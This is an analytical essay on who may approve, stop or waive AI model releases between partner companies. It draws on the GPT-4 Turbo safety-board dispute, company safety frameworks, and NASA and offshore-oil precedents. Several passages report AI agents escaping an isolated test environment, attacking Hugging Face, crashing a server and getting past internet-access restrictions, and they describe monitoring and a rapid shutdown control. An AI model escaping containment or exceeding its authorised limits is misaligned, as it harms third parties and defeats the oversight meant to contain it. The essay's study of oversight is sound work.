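The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, reversed the companies' roles. OpenAI was the operator because it wanted to release the model, and Microsoft was the partner whose right to a review was at risk.

The main evidence comes from Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. In May 2026, the court in Musk's lawsuit saw a video of her sworn deposition. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. She answered "No" when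 a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth.

Peters says only that the model was one of OpenAI's GPT models and describes the safety board as the company's own. According to TechCrunch, Hagey's book identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and the board as the joint safety board, and reports that OpenAI's top lawyer denied having made the ruling.

Altman allegedly claimed, falsely, that the legal department had ruled that GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's approval. With the three GPT-4 features, he reportedly claimed instead that the board had given its approval. A false claim that no review was necessary can be harder to catch than a false claim of approval, because the people who hear it have no reason to expect any paperwork they could ask to see.

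Even a genuine ruling from OpenAI's lawyers would have been a weak basis for skipping the review. The two companies had defined the thresholds together, and Microsoft had as much interest as OpenAI in how they were applied. If one company's lawyers could decide alone that a model fell outside the agreement, that company could release any model without having to waive a review.

Murati's testimony is the strongest evidence for any of the three episodes, because she described under oath what Altman and Kwon had told her. However, she has no direct knowledge of what Altman believed. She called the difference between the two men's accounts "misalignment", a mild word that leaves room for a misunderstanding. She has also since founded a company that competes with OpenAI.

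Other parts of her testimony make it harder to dismiss her as simply hostile to Altman. She described her criticism as "completely management related". She also faulted the directors for how they removed him, saying that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, her wider complaint was that he told one person one thing and another person the opposite. That habit is particularly dangerous for a safety check, because each person may agree to a release believing that someone else has cleared it.

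Murati stopped the alleged false ruling from taking effect by asking Kwon, the company's top lawyer, who was supposed to have made it. As chief technology officer, she could easily speak to him directly. An engineer preparing the launch might not have known whom to ask, or might have hesitated to check up on the chief executive. Murati was also unsure whether the model needed a review, so she sent it for one without waiting to establish exactly what Kwon had advised.

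### A hypothetical question at the trial

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave a different account of the GPT-4 Turbo release. Piedmont Exedra reports that he contended Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was necessary. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on nonprofit organisations, to assume this was true. Schizer answered that a board of directors could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

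Schizer's answer is not evidence that OpenAI skipped the review, because an expert witness gives an opinion on facts that other people have to prove. Musk's side was also paying him $1,500 an hour. Murati, who was there, testified that the review took place. Both accounts could be true if the safety board reviewed the model only after its release, but her reported testimony does not give the date. Without that date, her sworn account is a better basis for judging what happened than a lawyer's assumption.

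His answer is more useful as a judgement about what directors should tolerate. Like Campbell, he thought a harmless outcome did not excuse a missed review. Harmless outcomes are to be expected when most models are safe.

### Altman's replies and the verdict

Altman also testified in May 2026. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility and cited testimony from Murati, Toner and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman told the court that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI, either through a controlling stake or by merging it with Tesla. That matters for judging why Musk sued, but it does not answer Murati's claim about the legal department.

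Altman has been similarly indirect elsewhere. Peters reports that when The Verge asked him why the directors had lost trust in him, he called that "a better question for them". On a call after his firing, the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception, and people on the call remember him answering, "I can't change my personality." thezvi notes that Altman neither recalls the remark nor denies it.

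Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company, TechCrunch reports. The comparison was a fair response to Musk, who had presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI misreported what the safety board decided.

OpenAI's new directors promised an investigation after Altman's return, which might have settled some of these questions. It ended without a published report, according to thezvi's summary of *The New Yorker*. Altman said he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on it. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". A published report would at least have let outsiders compare the directors' account with the safety board's records.

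The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reported that Musk lost the case. He had claimed that Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft betrayed the nonprofit's mission. His defeat therefore does not mean that the court accepted Altman's account of GPT-4 Turbo or found that Microsoft had permission for the test in India. The sworn testimony is still evidence about both companies.

Altman's dismissal was the only known penalty to follow from these events, and it did not last. TechCrunch describes the Indian test as one of the red flags that led the directors to fire him. McCauley said in her own video deposition that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". They also had complaints unrelated to the safety board, including Altman's undisclosed ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund. The directors reinstated him after nearly all of OpenAI's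 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned.

Microsoft ran the test, but the penalty fell on OpenAI's chief executive, Altman. OpenAI's directors could punish him for not telling them about it, but they had no such power over anyone at Microsoft. Any penalty for the bypass itself would have had to come from the agreement between the companies, and neither company mentions a penalty in its description of the safety board.

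### Whether the board still exists

It is unclear whether the safety board survived the agreements that Microsoft and OpenAI made in October 2025 and April 2026. Both companies now have their own review procedures. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out a procedure for deployment decisions and capability thresholds for dangers that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control over a model.

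OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to the public. According to the document, an advisory group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's directors may oversee them, and both bodies belong to OpenAI.

Separate procedures do not prove that the joint one has ended, since Microsoft already ran its own product review alongside the safety board in 2023. If it has ended, each company may still review a model that OpenAI supplies to Microsoft. But OpenAI would no longer have a vote on how Microsoft uses the model, Microsoft would no longer have one on what OpenAI releases itself, and each company could waive its own requirements without asking the other.

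## Who may approve, who may stop and who may waive

When Microsoft and OpenAI described their joint safety board, they did not explain who could waive a review or decide that a model did not need one. Partners who want a firmer agreement have to settle separately who can approve a release, stop one, waive a requirement, and decide whether a requirement applies. Even a developer with a vote on every launch can lose that protection if the distributor alone decides what counts as a launch.

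### The four powers

For each power, partners should ask who holds it, who appoints and pays that person, and whether the operator can overrule them.

The question about pay is easy to neglect. Suppose the distributor in the running example gives its safety reviewer a veto, but she reports to the head of the search product, who also sets her bonus. He can replace her after her first refusal without ever overruling her, and her successor will know why she was replaced.

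People can make a harmful scope ruling without noticing. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. On that account, OpenAI left out the monitoring because of this low estimate, without anyone waiving it.

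OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as one called Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. A rule tied to a named model leaves less room for argument than one that covers "dangerous" models, but someone still has to judge whether a new model is as capable as Sol.

Partners can also agree that the check applies in doubtful cases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, states that the company has treated models as crossing a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its new model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. The decision made the release harder, which is some evidence of good faith. But OpenAI made it alone, and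 a partner who disagreed with the next decision would have no vote.

### Choosing a consent rule

If both partners must approve, they may deadlock. A third voter can break the tie, but it may favor the partner that appointed it. For example, if the distributor hires an evaluator and gives it a seat, the developer may lose every contested vote two to one.

The partners could also give each party a veto only on named risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and let the operator decide everything else. This would avoid a lot of delay. Suppose one release in five involves a named risk. With the error rates used earlier for two independent reviewers, the partners would wrongly block about 23% of safe models, compared with 36% if every release needed both approvals. An unsafe model would still have a 1% chance of being released where a named risk is involved, but a 10% chance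 elsewhere.

This rule does not cover any new danger that is missing from the list. A veto on weapons and hacking, for example, would not have covered GPT-4o's flattery. A partner could also stretch a named risk to cover a barely related complaint, so someone else has to decide whether the veto applies.

A neutral chair can do that job and can also cast the deciding vote when two partners disagree. This gives the same results as a majority vote of three, but the chair needs to examine only the disputed cases. If 5% of models are unsafe, the two reviewers in the earlier example disagree about 313 models in every 1,000. That's a lot of work for one person, though real partners would probably settle many of these disputes by running another test.

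The chair helps only if neither side controls the appointment. A chair who always sides with the operator lets the operator waive every refusal. This might leave the partner worse off than an open waiver would, because the chair's vote would make the release look independently approved. Joint appointment, equal pay from both sides and a fixed term reduce this risk, but a chair who hopes for reappointment may still try to please whichever partner seems more likely to oppose it.

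### Any party may stop, no party may proceed alone

The most protective arrangement requires every party to approve a release and lets any one of them halt it afterwards. It makes stopping easier than launching because the parties can usually reverse a mistaken stop by resuming the release, but may be unable to undo the harm from a mistaken launch. Nobody can recall instructions for a weapon once a chatbot has given them out. In the running example, a stop would return 400,000 people to the search assistant they were using the week before, so the distributor would lose little more than time if the stop proved unnecessary.

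Stopping a model can sometimes cause harm. If hospitals use a model to find security flaws in their software, halting it for two weeks leaves some flaws open for that long. Partners should check whether an older model or a manual process can take over before assuming that stopping is the safe choice.

Letting any one partner stop a release also means that some safe releases will be blocked. If each of five partners wrongly stops a safe release 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, about 23% of safe releases will be stopped by at least one partner. The partners are often rivals, so some may also block a safe release deliberately.

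Requiring a party to give written reasons for stopping a release makes it riskier to invent a pretext, because the other side can test the claim and keep a record of false ones. The party should be able to stop the release immediately and write the reasons afterwards, say within 24 hours. Otherwise the release might continue through its most dangerous hours while a careful engineer writes them.

A time limit on stops restricts what an obstructive partner can gain. If a stop lapses after ten working days, the partner can hold back a rival's product for months only by issuing more stops, so the agreement should require new evidence for a second one. The ten days should begin only when the operator has handed over the logs and test results that the partner needs. Otherwise the operator could withhold them until the stop lapsed.

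A lapsed stop should not let anyone proceed alone. Both partners approved the release before one of them halted it, and that joint approval takes effect again when the stop ends. An initial refusal to approve should never lapse, because the operator could then obtain consent by waiting.

Time limits on stops suit faults that a partner can investigate quickly. If the decisive test takes three weeks, a ten-day stop will end before the result is known. Letting a chair extend the stop solves this problem, but it also gives one more person the power to delay.

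People who see warning signs also need the authority to act on them. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face came the following weekend. These signs are easier to read in hindsight, and an outside partner with the authority to stop the evaluations might have misread them too, but it would not have had an evaluation of its own to finish.

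Halting a model can be very fast once someone gives the order. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). OpenAI put the control into the systems that run its models, so each research team does not have to build its own off switch. A partner with authority to order a stop would want its staff to be able to trigger a similar control.

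### NASA's technical authority

After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, NASA had to consider who should grant waivers. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. Foam had also come loose on earlier flights, and managers came to see this as a maintenance problem, even though the design requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle.

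The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent engineering authority "responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them". Stephen Turcotte, a board member, explained why in a remark quoted by the aviation journalist Warwick: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The shuttle programme's managers were badly placed to judge whether a waiver was safe, because they had launch dates to meet and each waiver made that easier.

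NASA already had safety staff, but after the Challenger accident in 1986, investigators criticised its "silent safety" system for lacking resources, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that it had expected to find something very different 17 years later, but it found a safety culture that it described as straining to hold together what remained of a once robust programme.

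Besides granting waivers, the proposed authority would maintain the technical standards, decide what counted as an anomalous event, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, according to the list of duties reproduced by Spaceflight Now. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs.

If the authority had held only the power to grant waivers, a manager who expected a refusal could have declared that foam loss was normal and needed no waiver, or asked for a weaker standard. The investigators prevented both by giving the authority control of the standards and of what counted as an anomaly. They also wanted a separate safety organisation with authority over safety work at every level, according to the report summary published by Spaceflight Now.

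NASA adopted the plan in stages. An early step, described in NASA's 2004 plan, was the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which provided independent testing, analysis and review. It gave engineers a second opinion from outside their own programme, but that did not by itself include the power to refuse a waiver. In 2005 NASA made its chief engineer the independent technical authority, and he delegated the role to senior engineers outside the programmes.

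NASA later replaced the single waiver-granting body with something closer to joint approval. Under its 2021 rules for spaceflight programmes, engineering, safety and health each have a separate technical authority, still funded independently of the programmes it checks. A manager who wants relief from a requirement needs the relevant authority's agreement, and a disagreement can go up to the head of the agency. If the decision puts human life at risk, the people who will take the risk must also consent.

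Two features of this system are hard to copy in an AI partnership. Everyone at NASA answers to one administrator, while a developer and a distributor have no common superior and must create one by contract. Astronauts also know they are on a test flight, whereas the 400,000 users in the running example don't know that anyone is taking a risk on their behalf, so the partners have to represent their interests without asking them.

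### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI

OpenAI's internal reviewers have much less power than the authority proposed for NASA. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model with dangerous capabilities is safe enough to release. A Safety Advisory Group reviews each release covered by the framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

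The chief executive's office also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The office can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group also makes recommendations on proposed changes to the framework, and the leadership decides. The chief executive can therefore accept a risk, replace the people who warned about it, or change the standard that made it unacceptable. OpenAI's board of directors can reverse his decisions.

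The group's role may have weakened further. The 2025 framework made the advisory group responsible for reviewing every release in scope, but in November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. This could be loose wording in a public document, or it could reflect a change, since OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. A partner that relied on the group's review should ask whether it is still compulsory.

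The Safety and Security Committee is a stronger check because the chief executive does not control it. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions that protect the committee's position.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security matters. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. If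 OpenAI breaks the agreement, the state can take it to court in San Francisco.

The committee can therefore both approve and stop, and formally the chief executive can't overrule it. But most of the same people sit on both boards. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required that, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that Kolter was still the only director who did. OpenAI had appointed two new directors, but they sit on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

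The same group found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff. A committee without analysts has to rely on the company's account of its own tests. It's also unclear how far the committee's approval right extends, because OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". If the company's lawyers decide what that phrase covers, they also decide which matters need the committee's approval.

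The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when OpenAI announced the restructuring, a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter has since provided some evidence, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that its requests for more information had delayed others.

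This testimony shows that the committee has some power, but not how much. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back. A company can easily accept a short delay that matters little to it, so the real test would be a costly delay that the chief executive opposed. Without the names of the models or the length of the delays, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has faced that test.

None of these arrangements gives a business partner a vote on releases. Microsoft is not a party to the agreement with California and can't enforce it. The two attorneys general have a right to advance notice of certain changes, but they don't have a vote either.

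### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Other developers also keep the release decision inside the company. In the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since rewritten, Anthropic gave the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead, they had to tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the directors, what they had decided. A named officer makes safety concerns harder to overlook, but the trust had no vote on whether to release a particular model.

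Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required a governance body to find the safety case adequate before a model that had reached a danger threshold became generally available. This was closer to a real approval requirement than review by OpenAI's advisory group, because release depended on the body's agreement. However, the framework listed several councils that might make the decision, all within Google.

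Microsoft's documents describe many layers of oversight but are less clear about who can say no. Its *Artificial Intelligence overview* lists a board committee, a Responsible AI Council led by the president and the chief technology officer, and an Office of Responsible AI that reviews sensitive uses. A 2026 Microsoft report also describes a central process that verifies, before release, that staff have dealt with the risks. Microsoft's frontier framework of February 2025 left the final decision on high-risk models to executive officers or their delegates.

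| Company | Who decides on a release | Who else can intervene | Vote for an outside partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designate | Foundation's safety committee can halt it; the board can reverse it | None |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust must hear first | None |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | An internal governance body | Other internal councils | None |
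| Microsoft (February 2025) | Executive officers or delegates | Board committee oversees policy | None |

Each company wrote these documents about itself, so it isn't surprising that they give partners no vote. A separate contract could still provide one, as the agreement behind the Deployment Safety Board did. Without such a contract, the developer's internal review is not a shared check, because the developer can change the reviewers, the rules and the result without asking the distributor.

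### Scores for twelve companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) examined how clearly twelve AI companies had committed themselves. The researchers scored each company's published framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasoning and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

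They found that most companies described major go/no-go decisions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, though Anthropic scored 75% and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors, who might discover that a launch team had skipped a step.

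These figures measure what the companies have written down. A company whose safety chief is never overruled could still score zero because its framework doesn't mention her, while another might score well by describing a committee that never meets. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that the scoring involves judgement. They add that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

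The median score for risk governance was 20%, but a company that matched the best score any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion would reach 75%. This gap was larger than in any other area studied. Naming a decision-maker requires no scientific breakthrough, and usually at least one competitor has already done it.

Most frameworks are vague about who decides, but OpenAI's states plainly that the chief executive does, so a partner at least knows whom to contact. But naming the decision-maker does not protect against a bad decision. A framework could score well for naming someone while leaving that person free to ignore everyone else.

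### What the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows

In September 2026, OpenAI gave the best recent evidence that a company can stop itself from releasing a model. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of its most capable model, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back.

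OpenAI had also halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, after one of them got past restrictions on internet access. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家. OpenAI later said the pause came at "a real competitive cost", as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports.

These events suggest that an internal stop can hold under commercial pressure. OpenAI had a finished model, a planned date and strong competitors, and it still didn't release the model. Losing a flagship release is plainly expensive, though the company's claim about the cost deserves some caution because it was arguing for industry-wide rules at the time.

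It is much less clear who stopped the release. If the chief executive read the test results and decided to wait, he was using his ordinary power to make go/no-go decisions, and the episode shows that he judged well on that occasion. If the advisory group or the Foundation's committee forced the decision on him, the episode shows that OpenAI's checks can restrain its leadership. The public record doesn't show which happened, or whether anyone inside argued for going ahead.

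The case also doesn't show what would happen if a partner objected. OpenAI's own tests revealed the problem, and its staff acted on them. If Microsoft or an outside evaluator had found a fault that OpenAI considered minor, nothing in this episode suggests that their view would have prevailed. Cases in which a company released a model despite someone's concern are also less likely to become public, so a few visible stops are weak evidence of how often internal objections succeed.

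### A decision clause for the search trial

For the distributor's trial on 1% of its users, a contract could assign the four powers as follows.

1. The distributor may not give any member of the public access to a new or changed model until both parties have approved that release in writing. The approval must state the model version, the number of users and the country. Silence counts as refusal.
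2. A party that refuses must give written reasons within five working days. If the reasons concern biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over the model, the refusal is final. On any other ground, the chair may approve the release, in full or for fewer users.
3. Either party may stop a live release immediately and must give written reasons within 24 hours. The stop lapses ten working days after the other party has supplied the relevant logs, unless the chair extends it. A second stop of the same release requires new evidence.
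4. Only both parties together may waive a requirement or amend this clause.
5. The chair decides whether a model, feature or test falls under this clause, and whether a refusal concerns a risk named in paragraph 2. Until the chair decides, the parties must assume that it does.
6. The parties appoint the chair jointly for two years and each pay half the cost. Neither may dismiss the chair alone.
7. The distributor may return users to the last approved model at any time without approval.

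Suppose the developer refuses because its tests don't cover the main local language. That isn't a named risk, so the chair can review the evidence and might allow a trial with 40,000 users while the developer writes the missing tests. If those users report dangerous medical advice on the third day, the developer can stop the trial that afternoon. Paragraph 7 lets the distributor put everyone back on the old model immediately, without waiting for the two companies to agree.

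The distributor's lawyers could no longer claim that a 1% trial is only an evaluation, because the clause covers any access by the public. They could still argue that a small adjustment hasn't "changed" the model, but they would have to persuade the chair before the launch.

The developer might misuse the clause by describing an ordinary complaint as a cybersecurity risk to make its refusal final. Under paragraph 5, the refusal would stand until the chair ruled otherwise, so a slow ruling would help whoever wants to delay. The partners could set a deadline for these rulings, but they would then have to decide who wins if the chair misses it. For a search assistant that already works, the safer default is to keep the old model running.

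## When one partner runs the operation: lessons from offshore oil

Offshore oil companies have divided these powers by contract for decades. When several companies own the right to drill in the same place, they usually sign a joint operating agreement, which makes one of them the operator. The operator plans the well and runs the work. The other owners, known as non-operators, share in the costs, any oil and any losses. Contractors supply the rig and most of its crew.

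One such agreement covered the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which blew out on 20 April 2010 and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it. The blowout killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). BP's *Ratification and Joinder of Operating Agreement* (2009) lists BP as the operator with 65% of the lease, two Anadarko companies with a combined 25%, and MOEX Offshore with 10%. Separating the operator from the non-operators was not unusual. BP's earlier agreement with EEX Corporation (BP, 2002), written on a model form, did the same.

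### Which decisions needed the partners

The Macondo agreement sorted decisions into four classes. Some needed every party's consent. Others needed the votes of at least two parties with a combined 50%. A third class went to an "election", in which each party chose whether to join an operation and pay for it, and parties with a combined 10% could approve it. BP could decide everything else alone.

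| Decision | Whose agreement BP needed |
|---|---|
| Drill an exploratory well | Parties with 10%, so BP alone was enough |
| Change the well plan before drilling | Every participating party |
| Change the plan during drilling, for safety or good practice | Nobody's, within the approved scope and budget |
| Stop drilling early because of conditions in the well | Nobody's |
| Stop drilling early for another reason | Every participating party |
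| Seal the well temporarily after reaching the target depth | Parties with 10%, so BP alone was enough |
| Plug the well permanently | Two parties with 50%, unless BP judged the well unsafe |

The partners had the most influence before drilling began, when any of them could block a change to the plan. After that they had very little. The three other companies held only 35% between them, so they could not win a vote without BP.

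BP's partners also could not stop drilling without everyone's agreement, including BP's, even if they considered the well unsafe. BP could halt drilling based on its own opinion of conditions in the well, and it never had to do anything it considered unsafe. The partners could remove BP as operator for a serious breach, but BP had 30 days to correct the breach, and removal took at least 90 days to take effect.

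There is a good argument for giving one company this much control. A drilling crew may have minutes to respond to a change in pressure, and four companies can't hold a vote in that time. Everyone also knows who has to act in an emergency. But the arrangement offers little protection if the operator doesn't recognise the emergency.

The rule for parties that didn't answer a proposal is worth copying. Silence on a proposal to drill counted as declining to take part, while silence on a proposal to plug the well permanently counted as approval. The clause proposed earlier for the search trial already treats silence as a refusal to launch, and AI partners could also treat silence as consent to withdraw a model.

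### What the partners could see

BP had to send its partners a report on the previous 24 hours of drilling within eight hours. They could get live data if they had rights to use the same system and paid the extra cost. They could visit the rig, normally with 48 hours' notice, and inspect BP's safety files. BP also had to notify them of any blowout, death or spill of more than five barrels, but only after it happened.

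These rights worked for checking BP's spending or its general safety record, but they were too slow for a danger that developed in one afternoon. The drilling report covering the last test on the well would have arrived after the explosion. A partner watching live data might have seen the warning signs in time, but could only have asked BP to stop.

### BP and its contractors

BP's engineers in Houston designed the well and specified how to drill it. Transocean owned the rig and employed its crew, and Halliburton designed and pumped the cement. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, explains that two BP employees, called well site leaders, were always on the rig to direct the contractors.

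On 9 April, drilling mud began leaking into cracks in the rock. The weight of this heavy fluid holds back the oil and gas, but too much weight breaks the rock. BP stopped drilling at 18,360 feet instead of the planned 20,200, and told Anadarko and MOEX that "well integrity and safety" required it. So BP accepted a costly stop when the danger was obvious and drilling further would probably have made it worse.

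The next problem, the cement, was harder to see. Halliburton had to seal the bottom of the well with cement lightened by nitrogen bubbles, and its laboratory tests in February suggested that the mixture was unstable. In March it emailed BP one of these results as an attachment without pointing out the problem, and the commission found no evidence that BP examined it. A test in April also indicated instability, and the commission does not believe that Halliburton told BP. Halliburton then started another test, which usually takes 48 hours, but finished pumping the cement before that time was up.

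Even as the operator, BP therefore lacked some of the information it needed. It had also received a warning that nobody seems to have noticed. A partner that only receives copies of its operator's reports can likewise miss a danger, either because the reports omit it or because nobody notices the warning in them.

### A plan that kept changing

The Deepwater Horizon's crew was due to seal the well and leave, so that a smaller, cheaper rig could prepare it for production later. This is called temporary abandonment. The crew would replace much of the drilling mud in the well with seawater, which is far lighter, reducing the pressure at the bottom by about 2,350 pounds per square inch (psi). The cement there would then have to hold back the oil and gas.

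BP's plan of 12 April did not include a test of whether the cement could seal the well. A version circulated on 14 April added the test and had the crew set a second cement plug before replacing the mud between the seabed and the rig. BP sent the regulator a different procedure on 16 April. The final procedure, sent out at 10:43 a.m. on 20 April, had the crew remove that mud before setting the plug. BP's well site leaders had not seen it before. The National Commission found no evidence that anyone had formally assessed the risks of these changes.

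BP could probably make them without asking its partners, as long as they kept to the scope and intent of the approved plan. A partner that disagreed could use the agreement's dispute procedure, which gave senior managers up to 90 days to negotiate before arbitration. An election on the abandonment wouldn't have helped either, because BP's 65% was enough to approve it.

### The negative pressure test

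The negative pressure test, which BP had added, was the only test that checked the cement at the bottom of the well. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well to what it will be without the mud, closes the well and watches the pressure gauge. The pressure stays at zero if the cement is sound and rises if something is leaking in.

The crew began at 5 p.m. They could not get the pressure in the drill pipe below 266 psi, and when they closed the pipe, the pressure jumped to 1,262 psi. They found fluid leaking past a seal above the well, tightened the seal and tried again. This time the pressure fell to zero but climbed back to at least 773 psi. On the third attempt it climbed to 1,400 psi.

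BP's two well site leaders said that Jason Anderson of Transocean attributed the reading to a "bladder effect", in which mud above the closed seal pressed down on it and passed the pressure to the drill pipe. A BP trainee who was there did not recall anyone agreeing or disagreeing. Anderson died in the explosion, so investigators could not ask him.

Donald Vidrine, one of the well site leaders, then insisted on a second test using the kill line, another pipe into the same well. The kill line showed no flow or pressure for 30 minutes, but the drill pipe still read 1,400 psi. The two pressure readings should have been the same, and the crew never seems to have worked out why they weren't. At 8 p.m. the well site leaders, after consulting the crew, declared the test a success. The commission concluded that only a leak into the well could have caused the 1,400 psi reading.

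The rig exploded at 9:49 p.m. The National Academies also traced the accident to the decision to go ahead and abandon the well despite the results of repeated tests.

### Why nobody stopped the work

The people on the rig could stop work. They had already interrupted the test to fix a leak, and Vidrine had delayed the next step by asking for another test. At 9:08 p.m. the crew shut down the pumps for six minutes because regulations required them to check for oil before dumping used fluid into the sea. While the pumps were off, the pressure in the drill pipe rose by about 250 psi, which should have alarmed the crew, but nobody appears to have noticed.

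One likely reason is that the crew had no agreed definition of failure. ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation* reports that no federal regulation set basic procedures for the negative pressure test or minimum criteria for passing it. Someone who wanted to stop would have had to argue against the bladder effect in front of experienced colleagues. A written rule that any unexplained pressure meant failure would have shifted the burden of proof to those who wanted to continue.

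Stopping was also expensive. If the test had failed, BP might have needed many days to find and repair the fault. That morning it had sent home a team of technicians who were waiting to evaluate the cement. Earlier, Halliburton's computer model had showed that the well needed more centralizers, the devices that keep a well's steel lining in the middle of the hole, and BP had flown in 15. John Guide, a BP manager, objected that they were the wrong type and would take ten hours to install, and BP did without them. The commission noted that many of the risky decisions saved time and money, "whether purposeful or not", so the savings don't prove that anyone knowingly traded safety for them.

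It may also have been unclear who was in charge. Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* describes a reorganisation at BP that seems to have affected decisions in the final weeks, and quotes a message that included the question "What is my authority?"

Macondo is good evidence of how people can fail to use a right to stop work, but it cannot show how often this happens or whether most crews would have done the same. Investigators write about the days when nobody stopped and people died, because there is usually no accident to investigate when a crew stops in time.

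### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started fires that killed 167 people. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) puts the financial losses at about £2 billion.

The platform controlled maintenance through permits to work, written authorisations that staff issued from a central point so that one job would not interfere with another. According to BTW Media's summary of the public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, workers had removed a safety valve from a pump and closed the opening with a metal disc. The night shift, unaware of this, tried to start the pump. Cullen concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that fuel escaped at the disc.

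The procedure would have prevented this if people had followed it. According to the blog moonmetrix, maintenance and operating staff were supposed to inspect each job together and sign off the permit. But the operators were busy with their own handover at that hour, so maintenance staff got used to signing the permits alone and leaving them in an office. The operators in charge did not discuss suspended jobs when shifts changed. Cullen later gave a similar summary, quoted in Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years*, saying that there was no clear procedure for handovers and that the permit system was inadequate.

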